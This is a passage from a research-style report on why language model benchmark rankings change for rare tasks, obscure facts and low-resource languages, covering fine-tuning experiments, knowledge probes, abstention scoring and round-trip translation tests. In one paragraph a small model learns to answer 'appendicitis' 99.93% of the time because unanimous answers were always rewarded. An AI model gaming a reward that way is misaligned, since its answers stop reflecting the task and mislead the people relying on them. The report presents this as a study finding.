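Part of the disagreement comes from unequal preparation. Some developers add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data by its effect on benchmark scores. This isn't cheating as long as they leave out the test questions themselves, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article likens the resulting model to a worse student who crammed better for the exam.

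*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect on 56 base models, which are models not tuned for chat. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on examples of one kind of task. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems to prepare them for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point.

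The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by giving copies of the older models one round of this fine-tuning. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but the lead disappeared once both groups received the full fine-tuning. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which takes the answer text with the highest probability under the model. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored higher. Much of their advantage therefore came from practice with the format rather than from memorising questions.

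Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, studied how equal preparation affects rankings across many benchmarks. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, on subjects from grammar to medicine. First they tested all the models as released. Then they fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, using up to 50,000 examples, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. They scored each of the resulting 1,464 models (61 × 24) only on the benchmark it was trained for.

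The 24 benchmarks form 276 pairs. For the models as released, Kendall's tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, so about 24% of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to the other, almost the same share as in Epoch AI's data. After fine-tuning, tau averaged 0.76 and the share fell to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

The largest change was on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with short answers and no multiple-choice options. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The released models' ranking on NQ-Open was uncorrelated (a tau of 0.00) with their ranking on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After fine-tuning, the tau was 0.76. The training examples are unlikely to have supplied the facts for thousands of unseen questions, so they probably taught the models how to answer with facts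 they already had.

Noise explains little of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Their choice of benchmarks may have helped the method somewhat, because they left out five on which more than 20% of the models had failed to improve with fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning might also have created a new ranking instead of revealing an existing one. To check, the team measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning, using texts from 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, this ranking agreed with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so most of the final order existed before fine-tuning. The average was only 0.51 for models already tuned to follow instructions, because such tuning makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

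### General ability plus preparation

Zhang and colleagues infer that a single general factor orders the models and that unequal preparation disturbs the order. For model i on task j, once the difficulty of the task is set aside, this amounts to

score(i, j) = g(i) + p(i, j)

where g is the model's general ability and p is its preparation for that task, together with any noise. Let g have a variance of 1 across models, and let p have a variance of v and be unrelated from task to task. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 1/(1 + v). By Greiner's relation, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to v = 0.37 and a tau of 0.76 to v = 0.08. On this reading, fine-tuning removed about four-fifths of the task-specific variation.

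Principal component analysis provides a check on the equation. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the first component accounted for 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% after it, fairly close to the equation's predictions of 74% and 93%. The equation does worse on the second component, predicting about 1% or less when the actual figures were 13% before fine-tuning and 7% after. A model with an unexpectedly high score on one benchmark must therefore tend to do well on related ones too, either because the same preparation helps on several tasks or because there is a second ability.

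If no developer has prepared for a rare task, p is about zero for every model and only g remains. The correlation between an ordinary benchmark and the rare task is then 1/√(1 + v), or 0.85, and about 17% of model pairs change order. Between two ordinary benchmarks, 24% change order, so rankings on the rare task should be easier to predict than rankings on a common one.

The prediction changes if a few developers happen to have relevant data, perhaps because one of them bought an archive of veterinary records. If preparation for the rare task varies as much between models as general ability does, the correlation with an ordinary benchmark falls to 0.60, and about 29% of model pairs change order. In this account, uneven preparation disturbs the ranking, and it may be more common for rare tasks because every developer knows about the popular ones.

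### What the general factor consists of

The first component accounts for 86% of the variation, but much of it reflects the scale of training, since it rises with the compute used to train the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, or only models from one family, the agreement changed a great deal.

| Models compared | Tau as released | Tau after equal fine-tuning | Pairs that still change order |
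|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Pythia family, 0.07 to 12 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.88 | 6% |
| Yi family, 6 to 9 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Any family, 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 | 15% |
| Any family, 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Any family, 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 | 29% |

The eight Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text but differ enormously in size, and after equal fine-tuning, they rank in nearly the same order on every benchmark. The Yi models used similar amounts of compute, and their order stays unstable. Range restriction is expected to cause some decline in agreement between rankings. Still, among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, more than a third of the pairs change places between benchmarks even after equal preparation, which is discouraging for a buyer who wants the best model of that size.

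Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reached a similar view using scores from a public leaderboard of open models. The dominant factor in the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted scores more accurately on tasks left out of the fit.

Other studies of models as released also find a large first factor, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it explains 75% of the variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later figure is based on only four models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead divides performance into several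 stable skills, such as general language understanding and handling long documents.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of benchmark scores accounts for about half the variation among recent models. The second is barely distinguishable from noise, but the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models that score high on the second component tend to do well on agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, and poorly on vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI connects this pattern with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, which would make the pattern a case of unequal preparation.

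The article also gives two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The explanations differ on rare inputs, because in a contingent world nobody has worked on those, and the general factor is little help in predicting performance on them.

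The fine-tuning experiments favour the deep explanation somewhat. If each ability needed its own large investment, brief training on one benchmark should not have made the models' ranking on it match their ranking on the others. But all 24 tasks were well known, and the larger models had usually been trained on more text about everything. A second ability that matters mainly on rare inputs, such as storing obscure facts, could have gone almost unnoticed. Epoch AI suggests testing the question on an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained for, but adds that outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

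At the top of a leaderboard, the task-specific term can matter more than the general one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation of the same kind to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table to which anyone could submit an open model. Their equation gives each model a general factor and a factor for each benchmark. Tau between the published ranking and the ranking by general factor was 0.66. When the models were ranked by general factor, about 90% of the published top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the published top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

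If both sets of scores were normally distributed, nearly half of the top 1% should have stayed there. Something besides ordinary noise therefore affected the top rankings, and tuning for the leaderboard's benchmarks is a likely cause. For example, on the leaderboard's test of instruction following, the part of the score not explained by the general factor correlated with tuning choices and not with model size. A user with rare inputs who picked the top model in this table might have picked one whose lead came from preparation that didn't help with those inputs.

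### Inputs without a training set

Equal fine-tuning shows what models can do after preparation, but someone with rare inputs usually wants to know what they do without it. Most people use models as released, with whatever preparation the developer gave them, and some commercial providers do not readily allow fine-tuning. A task with thousands of training examples is also no longer rare for a model that has just trained on them, so the tau of 0.76 is not a forecast for rare inputs. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains the right way to judge whether a model is ready for use. Their models were small by current standards, and most of their benchmarks were multiple choice.

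Putting a few examples in the prompt has part of the effect of fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, the average tau for the released models rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A user with a rare task can often write five examples but not a thousand.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a form of equal preparation that needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first stage teaches the model the format by rewarding correct answers to a single question with a known solution. The second stage uses the test questions without their solutions. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct.

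Across models from several families, the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after equal preparation. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves, accuracy was almost the same on each, which suggests that training on the test questions did not inflate the scores. For one small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct testing, compared with about 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

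The method also changed comparisons between a base model and versions of it with further training. Reported maths scores for versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in reasoning were, on average, about 27 points above those of the base model. The gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way. The earlier scores came from the original papers, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the change. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still had a consistent lead after the same preparation.

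The experiment that came closest to testing rare inputs asked models to diagnose patients from hospital cases. This benchmark has no training set, and clinicians would have to write one. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored 21.9% as released, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after both stages. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical version of Gemma, went from 69.4% to 86%. Testing the models as released had understated what they could do by different amounts.

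The first stage was essential. Without it, a small Qwen model's accuracy was 25%. The model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers always earn the reward.

Majority voting also limits the method on rare inputs. It works when the most frequent answer is usually right, even if the model gives that answer less than half the time. If 10 of a model's 32 answers to an obscure question are right and 14 contain the same mistake, the training rewards the mistake. Similarly, Wang and Heckel rule out code generation because agreement between programs is poor evidence that they are correct.

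## Obscure facts

In this section, a rare input is a question about a fact that few documents in the training data state. Model rankings on reasoning and coding tests may not hold for these questions, because those tests mostly measure skills, which a model can apply to new inputs. For example, a language model that has learned to add can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. But its parameters have to contain the year a small museum opened, because nothing else it has learned implies the answer.

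Whether a model can recall a fact depends on how much the model can store and how often the fact appeared in training. Using controlled datasets, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of 526 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂(526), or about 9 bits, the capacity of four or five parameters. A model with billions of parameters also needs them for grammar and skills, and it must see a fact repeatedly to store it. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

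Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Within BLOOM, a family of open models, R² was 0.98. Such a line would result if a model stored the facts that its training data states most often, the number it stored were proportional to its size, and the test had equally many questions from each order of magnitude of frequency rank. Each tenfold increase in size would then add the same number of right answers. If the models also shared the same training data, a large model would store everything that a small one does, so the small one could not outscore it on any set of facts.

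Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often that particular fact appears in text, and the fame of its subject is only a rough guide to that. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Li found that, for subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but 47% of questions about founding or opening years. For subjects with articles in one to five languages, the figures were 30% and 26%.

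Li also asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists. Citation counts and the h-index, a related measure, explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised each scientist. Far more models recognised scientists linked to a very popular software tool than their citations would predict, probably because tutorials and blog posts repeat their names.

Frequency can also affect which version of a fact a model recalls. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. The best of 32 models recalled both accounts on only 52.4% of the questions and gave just one on nearly all the others. Models tended to recall the account that appeared in more documents. Larger models and longer reasoning reduced the omissions but did not eliminate them. A test that accepts a single answer would give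 full marks to a model that had never learned of the disagreement.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's benchmark has seven difficulty tiers of 200 questions each. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers, but it could not write enough hard ones because a model can only write questions about facts it can recall. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata and records of computer science publications. A typical one asks when a little-known institution opened, or asks for a researcher's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author.

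Six reference models define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six get wrong. A model's score is the average of its accuracies on the seven tiers, and a wrong answer lowers the score no more than a refusal does.

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Parameters (billions) | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
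|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 8 |
| 7 | None | – | 2 |

The last column comes from 93 open-weight models by 19 developers. The models have between 0.135 billion and 1,600 billion parameters. Across all seven tiers, the score rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Size makes little difference on tier 1, where almost every model does well, or on tier 7, where almost every model does badly. The order of models on tier 3 closely matches their order on the whole benchmark (rank correlation 0.965). The match is weaker for tier 2, which is easier (0.742).

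Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Among these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better (R² of 0.67) than the number in use at one time (0.41). This is consistent with all the parameters helping to store facts.

### Small new models against large old ones

Li then asked whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. The next table compares the new benchmark, Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), with four established ones. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short factual questions.

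| Benchmark | Open models | R² against the logarithm of size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| IKP | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

In a separate fit to 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, the gain on IKP was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li compares this with the Densing Law, an empirical estimate that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If the law applied to obscure facts, scores would have risen by about 1.29 points a month. Developers reported the figures for the other benchmarks themselves, and some of the rise on GPQA Diamond may reflect unequal preparation. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models.

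These trends predict a rank reversal. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, a new model can match the reasoning of a year-old model 2^(12/3.5), or 10.8, times its size. The new model should still score about 15.9 × log₁₀(10.8), or 16 points, lower on IKP. With slightly more progress in reasoning, it would outrank the older model on reasoning tests while still trailing it on IKP. The single-skill account of image classifiers doesn't allow this reversal because it describes each model with one number. Here, two numbers describe each model, its size and its release date, and the two kinds of test weight them differently.

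In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, the Qwen model scores 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index and the DeepSeek model scores 45. DeepSeek has 1,600 billion parameters to Qwen's 27 billion, so Li's line predicts that DeepSeek will lead on obscure facts by 15.9 × log₁₀(1,600/27), or about 28 points. Nine in ten models should fall within about 8 points of the line, so scatter is unlikely to reverse a gap that large. The gap is a prediction rather than a measured result for these two models.

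Longer reasoning is unlikely to close the gap. Li compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Thinking raised the IKP score by 2.3 points on average. The benefit was largest on tiers 3 and 4 and vanished on tier 7, which suggests that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but cannot supply facts it lacks.

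### Reversals that the question set removes

Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model had answered them correctly and a stronger one had not. Li takes this pattern as a sign that a question is ambiguous, and in many cases it probably is. But the pattern would also appear if the weaker model knew a fact that the stronger one didn't. A small model might recall the opening year of a museum because its developer used a local archive that the larger model's developer did not. Because Li removed all such questions, the remaining ones cannot show a weaker reference model outperforming a stronger one among the six.

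The choice of reference models also partly determines the slope. Since the tiers are equal in size, the first reference model should score about 1/7, the second 2/7, and so on. The first five range from 0.5 billion to 1,000 billion parameters and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A line through those five points rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li found for all 93 models. How closely the other 88 models follow the line is therefore better evidence for the effect of size than the slope is.

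In the first version of the paper, Li used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that Li's code had rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 9.4% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they offered as a sign of how unreliable the method was.

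The lack of improvement over time held in all their checks, including one that allowed for differences between developers. Li accepted the criticism and revised the scoring and the questions. The benchmark figures above come from the revised version.

The exchange also showed that the ranking of closed models depended on the scoring rule. Li's reply to Sturb and LawrenceC gives parameter estimates under several rules, each converted from a score through the line. With no penalty for wrong answers, the estimates were 7.6 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.7 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty as large as the reward for a right answer, and no rounding up of negative scores, both estimates were 1.9 trillion.

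### Knowing a fact and declining to guess

A model that can't recall an answer can guess or abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures both recall and abstention with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

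A grading model marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The Omniscience Index is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

and runs from −100 to 100. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H written as fractions, the formula becomes

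index = 100 × (A − H(1 − A))

A guess raises the expected index only if it is more likely than not to be correct.

Jackson and colleagues compared the Omniscience Index with the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten other benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on the Omniscience Index. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and larger model from Meta, scored above Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast on the Omniscience Index, although tests of general tasks generally placed it below the leading models. Jackson and colleagues name these exceptions but report no rank correlation, so the share of model pairs that changed order is unclear.

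Jackson and colleagues place Llama among the models with relatively low accuracy and few hallucinations, so much of its advantage came from abstaining. Its rise is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the prediction that large old models recall more facts. gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model with 16% accuracy, but it hallucinated more often.

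The results for four models show how much abstention can change their ranking. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus and the index values for the other three models follow from the formula.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |

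GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models in the study, while Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index. Of the five pairs of models in the table with different accuracies, three rank in the opposite order on the index.

The right ranking depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points. GPT-5 answered about 39% of all questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 36% correctly and 31% incorrectly, so GPT-5 scores higher only when λ is below about one sixth. Claude 4.5 Haiku overtakes GPT-5 when λ exceeds about 0.83. The Omniscience Index sets λ to 1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use 0.5, partly because a model that refused every question would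 have come fourth under the current rule.

Accuracy, too, partly reflects how willing a model is to answer, because a cautious model may withhold answers it would have got right. Claude 4.1 Opus gave a partial answer or none on about 33% of the questions. If it had guessed on all of those and been right on one in eleven, its accuracy would have matched GPT-5's. Li found a larger effect on IKP, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Refusals on tier 5 rose from 15% to 85% between the two models, so Sonnet 4 may have stored just as many facts as its predecessor.

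The Omniscience Index can still give evidence about knowledge. A model's accuracy and its share of wrong answers cannot add up to more than 100%, so its accuracy can be at most (index + 100)/2. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 on the Intelligence Index but scored −42 and −45 on the Omniscience Index. GPT-5 scored −10 at both its low and medium settings.

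The two small models were therefore at most 29% and 27.5% accurate, about 10 points below GPT-5's 39% at its high setting. These limits assume that the small models never abstained, so abstention alone cannot explain the gap. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size, but Li estimates 0.6 to 6.3 trillion parameters, which would make it far larger than either small model. This is good evidence for the prediction that small new models catch up on general benchmarks but stay behind on obscure facts.

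Rankings can also differ between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A law firm choosing a model would have done better to use the law score than either overall index, at least for questions about countries such as the United States and Britain, where many of the sources came from.

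### The leaderboard a year later

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's. That implies a hallucination rate of about 85%. It led because it answered more questions correctly, even though it rarely abstained.

In October 2026, the company replaced the benchmark with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The index is now called the Net Score.

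A different model led each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

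From these figures, the formula gives Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of about 59% and Claude Fable 5.1 a hallucination rate of about 69%. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore had an accuracy about 9 percentage points higher, but it also answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better model. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three by Net Score, so its accuracy was at most 48%.

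The accuracy order and the index order still differ at the top, although the models are much better than those of 2025. Comparisons with the Intelligence Index have become harder to interpret because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of it (10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations). A model that does well on obscure facts gains on both indexes, which makes them agree more than two separate tests would. The reversals reported in 2025 did not have this problem, because the Intelligence Index then consisted of ten other benchmarks.

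### What search tools change

A model that can search the web does not have to store a fact to answer a question about it. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieving documents helped models with obscure facts they could not recall. With search, answering depends partly on skill, because the model has to choose a query, find a reliable page and read it correctly. Small new models have improved quickly at skills, so search could remove much of the advantage that large old models have on obscure facts.

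Accuracy also depends on whether the model searches when it needs to. Suppose the four models in the earlier table search whenever they would have abstained or given a partial answer, and 90% of these searches lead to a right answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku would answer about 72% of the questions correctly, Claude 4.1 Opus 66%, Grok 4 59% and GPT-5 49%. The original accuracy order would be reversed, because the models that guess most would search least. Searching on every question would remove this effect but take more time and money.

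The assumption of equal success favours the small model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym means in a particular field. A model that misreads the question may search for the wrong thing and return a well-sourced answer about another subject. Neither IKP nor AA-Omniscience tests models with search, so their rankings apply most directly to models that answer from memory.

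## Languages with little training data

Tens of millions of people speak Hausa and about ten million speak Swedish, but the web has far less text in Hausa, so Hausa is the rarer language for a language model.

Models generally perform worse in languages with little training data than in English, but their ranking changes only if the performance of the model that leads in English drops more than its rival's.

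### Why some models lose more than others

As with tasks, developers prepare unequally for different languages, both in how much text they collect and in which languages they support. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) lists 23 datasets covering 42 African languages, totalling 18 gigabytes. With so little text available, a developer who finds a few more books or radio transcripts can overtake, in those languages, one whose model is better in English. Of ten multilingual models in the same survey, all cover Amharic but only five cover Luganda. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models are strong in maths but have limited support for African languages, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026).

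Tokenizers add to the differences between models. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. A common kind starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while an Amharic word may stay split into several. The model then has to infer the word's meaning from fragments that also occur in unrelated words, and a given number of training tokens covers fewer Amharic sentences. Because developers use different samples, one model may need twice as many tokens as another for the same Amharic text.

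The type of task matters too. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation into African languages was much harder. A model can identify an article's topic from a few familiar words, but it has to produce every word of a translation. Two models that get similar scores on reading a language may therefore differ widely in how well they write it.

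Many tests in other languages are also translated from English. A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law when it is translated into Swahili, so the model with the best score may simply know the most American law.

### Translating there and back

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tests writing directly. Its benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), has 200 English texts, including research abstracts, passages with implied meanings, and slang. A model translates each text through a chain of four languages and back into English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Six other chains, three high-resource and three medium-resource, use languages with more text.

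Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text passes with a score of at least 80. Both texts are in English, so the comparison doesn't require any Quechua.

The researchers ran 22 configurations, counting a model with and without thinking as two. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 86.7, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano had the lowest, −7.7. (Scores fall below zero when deductions exceed 100 points.) On the high-resource chains, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 and Qwen3.5-397B with thinking averaged 88.9. On the two low-resource chains, Gemini 3 Flash still ranked first with 75.4, but the same Qwen configuration came second with 43.7, so the gap between them grew from about 2 points to 32.

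The next table gives the percentage of texts that passed for six of the configurations.

| Configuration | High-resource chains | North Europe | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 95.5 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8 | 79.5 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 89.5 | 87.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (no thinking) | 89.0 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
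| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 80.0 | 53.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 11.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are practically tied on the high-resource chains. Gemma 4 beats Qwen3.5 by 19 points on the African chain but loses to it by 11 on the South American one. With 200 texts per chain, each of these gaps is almost four standard errors from zero. The two models' ranking clearly reverses between these groups of rare languages, and the results on common languages did not predict this. Gemma 4 and GLM-5 similarly switch places on the North European chain (Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian). A single ranking for "low-resource languages" would hide these differences.

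Ranking the 22 configurations by average score gives a tau of 0.95 between the high-resource and medium-resource chains, with only 5 of the 231 pairs changing order. Between the high-resource and low-resource chains, tau falls to 0.60, and 46 pairs change order. Tau with the high-resource chain is 0.62 for the African chain alone and 0.25 for the South American chain. Two unrelated rankings of 22 configurations would typically give a tau within about 0.15 of zero, so 0.25 is only weak evidence that the South American ranking is related to the high-resource one.

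Much of this decline is a floor effect. In 42 of the 46 pairs that change order, at least one configuration has an average below zero on the low-resource chains, which means its output is useless. Nemotron 3 Nano, last on the high-resource chains, ranks ninth by pass rate on the low-resource ones because 3% of its texts passed, which is too few to justify choosing it for Guarani. The other 4 pairs are among the eight configurations with positive averages on the low-resource chains, and the two configurations in each pair were at most a point apart on the high-resource chains.

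The chains also exaggerate differences in skill. A text goes through five translations, and one bad step can ruin it. If each step preserved the meaning with the same probability q, independently of the others, the pass rate would be q⁵. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate of 59.2% on the low-resource chains would then correspond to a q of 0.90, and the runner-up's 32.0% to a q of 0.80. The chains also make it impossible to tell whether a model failed at Quechua or at Guarani, as Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge. (By pass rate, the runner-up is Gemma 4 instead of Qwen3.5, so even second place depends on the scoring.)

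### Maths scores in other languages

Developers usually support claims about multilingual skill with translated maths problems or multiple-choice exams. Skorobogat and colleagues compared two such tests with LMArena users' votes, using three open models of similar strength, each with and without thinking. MT-AIME24, which consists of competition maths problems translated from English, had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the user ratings. INCLUDE, which uses exam questions written in many countries, had a rank correlation of −0.26. Round-trip translation, in which a model translates text into another language and back, had a correlation of 0.94.

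Scores on MT-AIME24 correlated strongly with scores on AIME25, a maths test in English (0.94), as did scores on INCLUDE with scores on MMLU-Pro in English (0.83). The team read one Qwen model's wrong answers to maths problems in French, Russian and Thai, and found that it had understood every problem but reasoned badly. Most models also wrote their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can write good Thai.

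Six configurations is a small sample. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items has a standard deviation of 0.45, so −0.09 and −0.26 are compatible with no relation or a moderate positive one. The error analysis is better evidence that maths skill and language skill do not always go together. The 0.94 for round-trip translation also comes from Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, which all have plenty of text. No one has tested whether round-trip scores match the opinions of Hausa or Quechua speakers.

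### The same language with different content

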